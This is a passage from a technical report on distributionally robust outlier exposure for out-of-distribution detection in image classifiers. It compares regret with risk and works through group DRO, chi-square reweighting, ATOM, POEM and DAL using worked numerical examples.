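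One of their examples amounts to predicting a biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability $\mu$, which can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The predictor chooses one number $f$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between $f$ and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The expected loss is

$$(f-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The second part is noise, which no prediction can remove, so the regret is $(f-\mu)^2$. The table compares a fair coin with one that always lands heads.

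| Prediction $f$ | Loss, fair coin | Loss, always heads | Regret, fair coin | Regret, always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

At a prediction of 0.6, the distributions with the highest risk and the highest regret differ. The fair coin has the higher loss, 0.26, but the best possible prediction would reduce it by only 0.01. The coin that always lands heads has a loss of 0.16, and a better prediction could remove all of it.

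Minimising the worst-case risk gives a prediction of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 on every coin in the set. Minimising the worst-case regret gives a prediction of 0.75, which cuts the worst regret from 0.25 to 0.0625 but makes the losses unequal and raises the worst loss to 0.3125.

### When regret gives the worse answer

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with three predictors and two distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, where minimizing worst-case risk arguably selects the better predictor. One loss in their example is slightly above 0.5, and this report uses 0.51 for it.

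| Predictor | Loss on $P_1$ | Loss on $P_2$ | Regret on $P_1$ | Regret on $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimizing the worst regret selects $f_2$, whose worst regret is 0.5, over $f_3$, whose worst regret is 0.51. Yet $f_3$ is only 0.01 worse on $P_1$ and is 0.5 better on $P_2$. The problem is that regret on $P_1$ is measured against $f_1$, which has zero loss there but is useless on $P_2$, so nobody who needed to handle both distributions would choose it.

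Regret is also harder to compute. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the direct approach of training a separate model on each distribution, recording its loss, and subtracting that from the shared model's loss. This is practical for a short list of distributions. Zhang, Bai and Tu call the resulting optimization problem very challenging in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023). They estimate the lowest losses during training and show that the errors in these estimates stay under control.

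A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so DOE and W-DOE use a gradient-based estimate that takes less computation. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantees cover only test distributions that reweight the training data, so they do not apply to new kinds of outliers.

### Does regret differ from risk in outlier exposure?

The argument about noise does not apply directly to outlier exposure, because the coins differ in how random their results are, while every outlier has the same fixed target, an even split over the classes. The remaining argument is that a network cannot fit some outliers. Neither the DOE paper nor the W-DOE paper checks this argument in the following way, and there appears to be no published reply to it.

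The outlier loss is the divergence from an even split plus the constant $\log K$. A divergence is never negative, so

$$\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x) \ge \log K$$

for every network and every input, with equality when the network gives each class a probability of $1/K$. A network can do this for all inputs at once. If the weights and constants in its last layer are all zero, its logits are always equal and it always predicts an even split. Its loss is then $\log K$ on every outlier distribution, however strange the outliers are.

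If the model class contains this network, the lowest possible outlier loss is $\log K$ on every distribution, and

$$\mathrm{WOR}(\theta) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big] - \log K$$

Worst-case OOD regret then equals worst-case risk minus a constant, so the same distribution is worst for both and the same weights minimise both. Suppose a ten-class network has an average outlier loss of 2.40 on textures and 3.10 on scenes. Subtracting the constant, 2.30, gives regrets of 0.10 and 0.80, so scenes are the worst kind of outlier by either measure.

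The last layer of an ordinary image classifier can have zero weights, even if the size of the weights is limited. The result holds for any ambiguity set, including a Wasserstein ball. It also holds for the version of regret in DOE's training objective, which adds the same perturbation to the weights of both the trained network and the comparison network. The comparison network's weights can be chosen to cancel this perturbation exactly.

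As defined, regret does not identify outliers that the network cannot fit, because a useless classifier fits all of them perfectly. Like $f_1$ in the example above, this classifier sets the standard for the outlier loss while failing at the other task.

The W-DOE paper itself says, after its theorem on robust training, that the lowest possible outlier loss is typically a negligible constant for large networks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's reason for choosing regret, which is that some outliers have a high loss that the network cannot reduce. In its one-dimensional simulation, the paper also says that the lowest loss is close to zero when the outliers are reasonably far from in-distribution data. But the distance would matter only if the comparison network also had to accept in-distribution data, which the definition does not require.

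In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues got better results with a regret-based search than with a risk-based one. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 25.74% with regret and 30.33% with risk, while AUROC was nearly the same, at 94.25% and 94.01%. Ordinary outlier exposure with the same MaxLogit score had an FPR95 of 35.95%, so the risk-based search already achieved more than half of the improvement in FPR95.

Exact regret and exact risk would choose the same outliers, so the 4.6-point difference must come from the gradient-based estimate, other details of the search, or chance. In the W-DOE paper, five runs of DOE on CIFAR-100 gave FPR95 values from 25.11% to 27.55%. The difference is larger than that range, but the DOE paper reports only one result for each version in this comparison. The experiment gives some support for using the estimate to search, but it does not show that regret itself is a better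 objective.

### Including the in-distribution loss

The argument for regret makes more sense if the comparison network must also classify in-distribution data. Write $R_{\text{in}}(\theta)$ for the in-distribution loss, as before, and define the combined loss on an outlier distribution $Q$ as

$$J(\theta; Q) = R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big]$$

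The combined regret is $J(\theta; Q) - \inf_{\theta'} J(\theta'; Q)$. A network that always predicts an even split now has a high in-distribution loss, so the regret is no longer measured against it.

The best prediction at each input follows from minimising the two losses together. Let $d(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability densities of in-distribution data and outliers at $x$, and let $P(k \mid x)$ be the probability that an in-distribution input $x$ belongs to class $k$. With no limits on the network, the best prediction is

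$$p_k^*(x) = \frac{d(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \lambda\, q(x)/K}{d(x) + \lambda\, q(x)}$$

This prediction is a weighted average of the class probabilities and an even split across the classes. The more likely the input is to be an outlier, the closer the prediction is to an even split. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly found that the score from outlier exposure combines the probability that an input is in-distribution with its class probabilities.

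If outliers never overlap with in-distribution data, a flexible enough network can predict the right class probabilities on in-distribution data and an even split across classes on outliers. The lowest combined loss is then the lowest in-distribution loss plus $\lambda \log K$ for every $Q$, so regret again equals risk minus a constant. Maximizing regret can select a different outlier distribution than maximizing risk only when some outliers look like in-distribution data, or when the network is not flexible enough to treat the two groups differently.

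In an example with two classes and $\lambda = 1$, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 on all in-distribution images. One kind of outlier looks exactly like those images, so the network makes the same predictions for it. Another kind looks completely different, and the network gives one of the classes a probability of 0.85 on those outliers.

| | Look-alike outliers | Clearly different outliers |
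|---|---|---|
| Outlier loss | 1.124 | 1.030 |
| Lowest possible outlier loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Regret, outlier loss only | 0.431 | 0.337 |
| Combined loss | 1.252 | 1.158 |
| Lowest possible combined loss | 1.125 | 0.693 |
| Combined regret | 0.127 | 0.465 |

Maximizing either risk or the original regret selects the look-alikes. But the network cannot make confident predictions on in-distribution images and uncertain ones on outliers identical to them. Its best compromise is a probability of 0.75, which lowers the combined loss by only 0.127. The combined loss can fall further with the clearly different outliers, so maximizing the combined regret selects them, as intended in the W-DOE paper.

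Some evidence suggests that the two tasks compete in real networks. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes with a different appearance. The DOE paper's proof of a learning bound assumes no such competition, since it takes the model class to be large enough for one network to minimise both the in-distribution loss and the worst regret.

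Training with the combined regret would require estimating the lowest achievable combined loss for each candidate distribution. That loss does not depend on the current weights, so once the search has chosen a distribution, the weight update is the same as for risk. Using regret could therefore improve training only if it led the search to choose better outliers.

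## Reweighting and selecting the outliers already in hand

The simplest ambiguity sets contain only reweightings of the existing auxiliary outliers, with no new images. The inner search gives more weight to outliers the network handles badly and less to easy ones. It needs either a list of the kinds of outlier or a limit on how far the weights can move.

### Groups known in advance

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the version with a list, called group DRO. They used it for classification, but the same objective works with the outlier loss. Suppose every auxiliary outlier has a group label, such as "texture" or "scene", and let $P_g$ be the distribution of outliers in group $g$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the $m$ groups, and the worst mixture is simply the group with the highest average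 loss:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big] = \max_{g = 1, \dots, m} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big]$$

An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually:

1. Draw a training example and note its group.
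2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{s\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $s$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the network on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.

If three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, updating each group once with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51. If the losses stayed the same, the third group would have 99.9% of the weight after ten rounds. In practice, the network improves on that group as its weight grows, and another group may then have the highest loss.

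According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), training ideally ends with the same loss on every group, provided the labels are equally noisy. Outliers meet this condition because they all have the same target. But a very easy group can finish with a lower loss than the others and almost no weight.

Group DRO has little effect if the network can fit all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. It fitted almost every training image, and its test accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every image. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%. Similarly, if a network already gives nearly even predictions on all its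 auxiliary outliers, reweighting them will change little.

Sampling equally from each group does not achieve the same thing as group DRO, because some groups are harder than others. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with group DRO.

Small groups cause a further problem, because a network can memorise them. On photographs of birds against different backgrounds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. A rare kind of outlier may therefore look easy in training and get too little weight. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by experiment. On the bird photographs, this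 raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet could serve as groups for outlier exposure. That is many more groups than the four or six in the main experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, and the classes may not match the differences that make outliers hard to detect.

### Reweighting without group labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted speech recognisers and similar systems to work well for minority groups that nobody had identified. They limited how far the weights could move using the chi-square divergence. If the original weights are $p_i$ and the new ones are $q_i$, it is

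$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right)^2$$

The ambiguity set contains all weightings with a divergence of at most $r$. For a fixed divergence, the average loss rises most when each relative change in weight is proportional to the difference between that loss and the mean. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst weights are therefore

$$q_i = p_i \left(1 + \sqrt{r}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sigma}\right)$$

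where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case loss is $\bar\ell + \sqrt{r}\,\sigma$.

Suppose three equally common kinds of outlier have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.356. With $r = 0.25$, the square root is 0.5, and the weights change as follows:

| Kind | Loss | Original weight | Relative change | Worst weight |
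|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 0.1 | 0.33 | −42% | 0.19 |
| Textures | 0.2 | 0.33 | −28% | 0.24 |
| House numbers | 0.9 | 0.33 | +70% | 0.57 |

The loss rises from 0.40 to $0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.356 = 0.58$. As the limit increases, the weight of scenes falls to zero at $r \approx 1.41$, and house numbers have all the weight at $r = 2$. The loss is then 0.9, and raising the limit further has no effect.

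In training, each $i$ is a single image, so the search doesn't need to know which images are textures. Hashimoto and colleagues protect groups by setting $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data. For three equal groups this gives 4, although 2 is enough in the example. In general $1/\alpha - 1$ is enough, because focusing on one group raises the weight of any image by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$.

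Protecting a kind that makes up 1% of the auxiliary outliers thus requires a limit of 99. But this limit also lets the search put all the weight on any other 1% of the images, such as the hardest ones of every kind. The worst-case loss may then be much higher than the loss on the rare kind. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

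Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the same search in terms of a threshold $\eta$. (Their divergence includes a factor of 1/2, so the limit of 0.25 would be 0.125 in their paper.) Images with losses below the threshold get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. In the example, the threshold is −0.31, so all three kinds count. At $r \approx 1.41$ the threshold reaches 0.1, which is why scenes drop out.

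This is convenient for training because it replaces the inner search with a simple formula. In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues apply it to outlier exposure by replacing the outlier loss with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[\max\{\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x) - \eta,\, 0\}^2\Big]$$

and choosing $\eta$ by hand. A fixed threshold does not correspond to a fixed limit $r$, since the losses change during training. A threshold below $\log K$, about 4.61 for CIFAR-100, gives some weight even to outliers with perfectly even predictions.

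### Why new kinds get no weight

Now add a fourth kind of outlier, such as handwriting, that is absent from the auxiliary data. To see what happens to its weight, start with a kind that is merely rare. Raising its share from $p$ to $w$ takes a divergence of at least

$$\frac{(w - p)^2}{p(1 - p)}$$

The table shows the smallest divergence that gives the kind a weight of 10%.

| Original share | Divergence needed |
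|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 9.8 |
| 0.01% | 99.8 |
| 0% | Infinite |

The new distribution can only have probability where the original one does. Handwriting therefore keeps a weight of zero under any finite limit, however large the network's loss on it. Group DRO also gives it no weight, because every distribution in the ambiguity set is a mixture of the listed groups.

In the DAL paper, Wang and colleagues say that this limitation applies to every set based on an f-divergence, such as chi-square. That claim is too broad unless the set also forbids the support from growing, because total variation is an f-divergence and stays finite when some probability moves to new inputs. The limitation does hold for chi-square, and it is one reason DAL uses a Wasserstein ball, which allows the outliers to move.

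Reweighting can still even out performance across the kinds of outlier in the auxiliary set, as group DRO does across groups in classification. It offers no guarantee for other kinds, but training can still affect kinds that it gives no weight. Ordinary outlier exposure also gives no weight to unseen kinds, and it still helps with some of them.

### A test on CIFAR-100

In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues compared the chi-square method with ordinary outlier exposure. The results are averages over the five usual test sets.

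| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 45.68% | 87.61% |
| Chi-square DRO | 46.93% | 89.17% |

Reweighting made FPR95 slightly worse and AUROC slightly better. The paper gives one result for each method. Across the paper's five runs of outlier exposure, the standard deviation of FPR95 on individual test sets was about 1 to 3 percentage points, so a 1.25-point difference in FPR95 may be due to chance.

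The choice of score matters more. The figures for outlier exposure use MSP, but outlier exposure's FPR95 is about 10 points lower with MaxLogit. The paper doesn't specify the score for chi-square DRO. If it was MaxLogit, reweighting raised FPR95 by about 11 points.

Wang and colleagues blame the support limitation for the poor result. That limitation may explain why reweighting didn't help, but not why it did worse than outlier exposure, which has the same limitation. A badly chosen threshold or too much weight on unusual images could also be responsible. The comparison omits the difference in performance between kinds of outliers, which reweighting is designed to reduce and which can shrink even if the average stays the same.

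### How reweighting could help with unseen kinds

Reweighting could help with a new kind of outlier that shares features with a rare kind in the auxiliary set. Suppose 95% of the auxiliary outliers are photographs and 5% are line drawings. A simple detector measures clutter and thin strokes in each image, and its score is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that must add up to one. The score should be 1 for every outlier, and the loss is the squared difference from 1.

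Minimising the average loss gives clutter a weight of 0.95 and strokes a weight of 0.05. Minimising the loss on the worse of the two kinds of training outlier gives both features a weight of 0.5.

| Kind | Clutter | Strokes | Loss, average training | Loss, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (training) | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Drawings (training) | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Handwriting (new) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
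| Street scenes (new) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Smooth colour (new) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Worst-case training greatly reduces the loss on handwriting, even though the training data contained none. It also makes street scenes harder to detect, because they resemble the photographs it down-weights, and it doesn't help with smooth patches of colour, which have neither feature. The average over new kinds may or may not improve, depending on which kinds are in the test. A larger network might learn both features well and avoid the trade-off.

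Yu and colleagues observe that researchers usually study known groups and new domains with different data sets. Tests of known groups mainly measure performance on the worst group, while tests of new domains mainly measure average performance. A method designed for one may therefore look poor when judged by the other's measure. Duchi and Namkoong report better performance on unknown sub-populations in several experiments, but note that their method may not beat ordinary training when the change in the data is not the worst case.

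### ATOM: skipping the hardest outliers

Outlier mining selects some auxiliary outliers for training and leaves out the rest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, combined it with small changes to the images. Their network has an extra output for outliers, as in one of Shah's plant-disease experiments, and each epoch of training has these steps:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the auxiliary set.
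2. Compute the probability that the current network gives the outlier class for each candidate.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest, which puts the hardest outliers first.
4. Skip a share $q$ of the list from the top, and take the next 100,000.
5. Train on these outliers and the in-distribution data for one epoch. In half of each batch, first alter the outliers to raise the loss, changing each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount.

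With $q = 0$, the method selects the quarter of the candidates that are hardest for the network at the start of the epoch. This is exactly the worst-case distribution for that network if no image may have more than four times its original weight. Chen and colleagues deliberately move away from this worst case by skipping the hardest 12.5% of the candidates for CIFAR-10 and the hardest 50% for CIFAR-100, so every outlier they train on for CIFAR-100 is easier than half of the candidates.

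Training on the hardest outliers worked badly when the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 44.4% with no skipping and 26.9% when training skipped the hardest 12.5%. (The method's standard setting, chosen on separate validation images, gave 32.3%.) Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to auxiliary images that nearly duplicate the in-distribution data. No skipping was best with a small-image version of ImageNet, which contains fewer near-duplicates. Their results suggest that how well a worst-case search works depends on the pool of outliers.

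The small image changes in the last step are a true, though approximate, inner search. It resembles the search that Hein and colleagues ran on noise images and can produce images outside the original pool. Chen and colleagues tested ATOM's two parts separately on CIFAR-100, using ordinary outliers and outliers altered to fool the detector.

| Training | FPR95, ordinary outliers | FPR95, altered outliers |
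|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 36.9% | 99.97% |
| Image changes only | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Both | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement on ordinary outliers. It doesn't help against deliberate alterations on its own, but it helps a great deal when combined with the image changes.

Chen and colleagues also prove that selection can produce a detector that works on every outlier distribution lying almost entirely outside a ball around the in-distribution data. The proof assumes that the in-distribution data follow a normal distribution and that some of the auxiliary outliers surround the data in every direction. Selection can then discard the many easy outliers that hide the useful ones, but it could not supply outliers on a side where the pool had none.

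### POEM: choosing outliers near the boundary

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) selects the outliers that are hardest to tell apart from in-distribution data, rather than those on which the network is most wrong. It adds a linear layer that estimates a score $g(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$ from the network's features $\phi(x)$. Positive scores indicate an outlier, negative scores indicate in-distribution data, and a score of zero means the two are equally likely.

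The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$ of this layer, called the posterior, which shows how plausible different weights are given the data so far. Each epoch then has these steps:

1. Draw one set of weights $w$ at random from the posterior.
2. Draw a pool of 400,000 auxiliary outliers and compute $g(x)$ for each.
3. Keep the 50,000 outliers with $g(x)$ closest to zero.
4. Train the classifier for one epoch on these and the in-distribution data, using the energy loss.
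5. Update the posterior using features from the last four epochs, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for in-distribution data.

Drawing the weights at random varies the selection while the boundary is still uncertain. If the method always used its best estimate, an early mistake could permanently exclude some useful outliers.

The following example shows how the selections differ. Each method chooses two of six outliers, and ATOM skips one. For simplicity, all three methods use the same estimates, given below.

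| Outlier | $g(x)$ | Estimated probability of being an outlier | Two hardest | ATOM | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 2% | Yes | | |
| B | −3.0 | 5% | Yes | Yes | |
| C | −0.3 | 43% | | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | 55% | | | Yes |
| E | 1.5 | 82% | | | |
| F | 5.0 | 99% | | | |

POEM leaves out A and B, the two worst mistakes. That is sensible if they are in-distribution images that were included in the auxiliary set by mistake, but if they are true outliers, leaving them out removes the cases that min-max training would concentrate on. Ming and colleagues support their choice with a theorem in which outliers near the boundary improve a bound on the detector's error. The bound applies only to outliers from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, not to unseen kinds.

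With the same energy loss on CIFAR-100, choosing outliers with POEM instead of at random reduced average FPR95 over six test sets of unseen kinds of outliers from 19.25% to 15.14%. Training on three times as many random outliers reduced it only to 19.19%. POEM added no new images to the pool, so choosing better among existing outliers can improve detection of kinds outside the auxiliary set, though the selection has no guarantee for those kinds.

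## Searching among nearby distributions

Reweighting cannot give any weight to kinds of outlier that are missing from the auxiliary set. DAL, short for Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning, gets around this by letting the auxiliary outliers move. Wang and colleagues use this ambiguity set:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{\, Q : W(Q, \hat D_{\text{aux}}) \le \rho \,\}$$

Here $\hat D_{\text{aux}}$ gives each of the $m$ auxiliary outliers probability $1/m$. The set is called a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ because it contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of $\hat D_{\text{aux}}$.

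Suppose handwriting is missing from the auxiliary set and lies at a Wasserstein distance of 20 from it. Giving handwriting a weight of 10% moves a tenth of the probability an average distance of 20, so the resulting mixture is at a distance of 2 from the auxiliary set. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 2 therefore contains the mixture, even though its chi-square divergence from the auxiliary set is infinite.

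### A price on distance

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so DAL can't check them one by one. It uses a duality result to replace the search over distributions with a separate search for each outlier.

Let $c(x, x')$ be the distance from an auxiliary outlier $x$ to a new position $x'$, and charge a price $\gamma \ge 0$ for each unit of distance. The best an outlier can do at this price is

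$$\phi_\gamma(x) = \sup_{x'} \big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x') - \gamma\, c(x, x')\big]$$

Now take any distribution $Q$ in the ball and the cheapest transport plan $\pi$ from the auxiliary outliers to $Q$. Subtracting the cost of moving and adding it back gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x') - \gamma\, c(x, x')\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(x, x')\big] \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_\gamma(x_i) + \gamma\rho$$

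The inequality holds because no outlier can do better than $\phi_\gamma$, and because the average distance is at most $\rho$. It is true for every price, so the lowest right-hand side over all prices is also an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that this limit is exact:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big[\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_\gamma(x_i)\Big]$$

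As an example, take two equally likely outliers, each with only one other place to go. Outlier A has a loss of 0.7 and can move a distance of 2 to reach a loss of 1.9. Outlier B has a loss of 0.8 and can move a distance of 4 to reach a loss of 2.0. With a radius of 1, the worst case moves A and leaves B where it is, because A gains more per unit of distance and moving half the probability by 2 uses up the radius. The average loss is then (1.9 + 0.8)/2 = 1.35. The dual formula gives the same answer at the right price:

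| Price $\gamma$ | $\phi_\gamma$ for A | $\phi_\gamma$ for B | $\gamma\rho$ plus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.75 |

With a penalty of 0.1, both outliers move, which takes more distance than the radius allows. With a penalty of 1.0, neither moves. If the radius were 2, the worst case would move all of A's probability and half of B's, and the average loss would be 1.65.

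### The algorithm

DAL starts from a classifier that has already had 200 epochs of ordinary training, and trains it for 50 more. It searches in feature space, using the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer instead of pixels. Wang and colleagues explain that a search over pixels is slow and easily gets stuck at poor solutions. Write $e(x)$ for the features of an image and $h$ for the last layer, which turns features into logits. Each training step on CIFAR works as follows:

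1. Draw 128 in-distribution images and 256 auxiliary outliers.
2. For each outlier, start with a very small random shift $p$ to its features.
3. Take ten gradient-ascent steps with step size $s$:

$$p \leftarrow p + s\,\nabla_p \big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(h(e(x) + p)) - \gamma \lVert p \rVert_1\big]$$

4. Update the price with step size $\beta$, and keep it between 0 and a maximum $\gamma_{\max}$:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \beta\,\big(\rho - \text{average of } \lVert p \rVert_1\big)$$

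5. Keep the shifts fixed and update the network's weights to reduce the outlier loss on the shifted features, together with the ordinary loss on in-distribution images.

The distance $\lVert p \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features. The penalty on distance falls if the outliers move less than the radius on average, which lets them move farther in the next batch, and rises if they move more.

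The algorithm printed in the DAL paper contains two apparent mistakes. Its formula for limiting the penalty always gives zero, so the radius would have no effect on training. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes the limits correctly and the radius did affect the experiments. The weight update also applies $\lambda$ to the in-distribution loss rather than to the outlier loss. This makes no difference in the CIFAR experiments, where $\lambda = 1$.

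### One search step by hand

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, and each logit equals one of the features. For an auxiliary outlier with features (2, 1), the network gives the first class a probability of 0.73, and the outlier loss is 0.81. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus $1/K$, which gives (0.23, −0.23). Increasing the first feature and decreasing the second makes the network more confident, wrongly, that the outlier belongs to the first class.

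Let the penalty weight be 0.1, the step size 1, and the random start (0.001, −0.001). The penalty pulls each shift towards zero with a strength of 0.1, so the combined gradient is (0.13, −0.13). After one step, the features are about (2.13, 0.87), the probability of the first class is 0.78, and the loss is 0.88. The loss has risen by 0.07, while the penalty for the distance of 0.26 is only 0.03.

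If the search stopped here and this outlier were the whole batch, the price update with DAL's CIFAR-10 settings, a radius of 10 and $\beta = 0.01$, would be

$$0.1 - 0.01 \times (10 - 0.26) \approx 0.003$$

Moving would become almost free in the next batch. The weight update would then reduce the network's confidence at the shifted features.

The exact search can give a very different answer. As the gap between the logits grows, the slope of the loss in this example approaches 0.5 per unit of distance. With a penalty of 0.3 per unit of distance, a short move adds more penalty than loss, because the slope at the start is only 0.23. But a move of 10 raises the loss by 4.7 and the penalty by only 3, and longer moves have an even larger net gain. A search that follows the local slope can miss these longer moves.

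Steps of a fixed size can also overshoot, because the penalty's gradient is as large for a tiny shift as for a large one. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the outlier should stay where it is, but the first step changes its shift to about (−0.27, 0.27) and makes the outlier easier to detect.

### The guarantee

Write $R_{\text{rob}}(\theta; \rho)$ for the largest expected outlier loss over the ball of radius $\rho$ around the true auxiliary distribution. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the robust training loss. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

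$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{real}}(\hat\theta) \le \min_\theta \big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{rob}}(\theta; \rho)\big] + \lambda L \max\{W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}}) - \rho,\, 0\} + \text{sampling error}$$

The distance term is smaller than in the bound for ordinary outlier exposure by up to $\lambda L \rho$, but the first term now contains the robust risk, which is larger than the ordinary risk.

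The dual formula shows how much larger it can be. If the price equals the Lipschitz constant $L$, moving never pays, because an outlier's loss can't rise by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then $\phi_L(x) = \ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)$, and since any price gives an upper limit,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta; \rho) \le R_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + L\rho$$

The attainable training risk can therefore rise by as much as $\lambda L\rho$, which would cancel the entire reduction in the distance term. For example, suppose $\lambda = 1$, $L = 0.5$, the distance between real and auxiliary outliers is 6, and the ordinary training risk is 2.5. Ignoring sampling error, the ordinary bound is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. A radius of $\rho = 2$ reduces the distance term from 3 to 2, but the training risk can then be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. The new bound is therefore between 4.5 and 5.5, and is lower than the old one only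 if the training risk rises by less than 1.

Once the radius exceeds the distance to the real outliers, the distance term is zero and a larger ball can only increase the training risk. The best radius for the bound is therefore no larger than this distance, which is unknown when the outliers are unseen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and list the lack of a very tight bound as the main theoretical limitation of their method. They give no estimate of $L$ or of the distance for their test sets, so readers cannot tell whether the bound improved in their experiments.

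### When the risk rises by the full amount

The robust risk of a fixed network rises by exactly $L\rho$ if the features can take any values and the last layer is linear, as in an ordinary classifier. The outlier loss is then a convex function of the features and is steepest far away, so the worst case moves a tiny share of the outliers a very long way.

In the two-feature example, $L$ is 0.5 and the outlier at (2, 1) has a loss of 0.813. The table shows three ways to use a radius of 0.3.

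| Share of probability moved | Distance moved | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.891 |
| 1% | 30 | 0.960 |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.963 |

The limit is 0.813 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.963. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the loss is bounded above, but if that bound is high, the rise can still be close to $L\rho$.

Robust training can still help here, for a different reason. Different networks have different Lipschitz constants, and if $L_\theta$ is the constant for weights $\theta$, exact robust training minimises

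$$R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda \big[R_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + L_\theta\, \rho\big]$$

This is ordinary outlier exposure plus a penalty on networks whose outlier loss changes quickly with the features. The penalty makes sense because the distance term in the bound for ordinary outlier exposure also grows with $L_\theta$, which outlier exposure does nothing to reduce. The benefit then comes from a less sensitive last layer, so the search doesn't have to find anything that resembles a real outlier.

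### When the ball reaches in-distribution data

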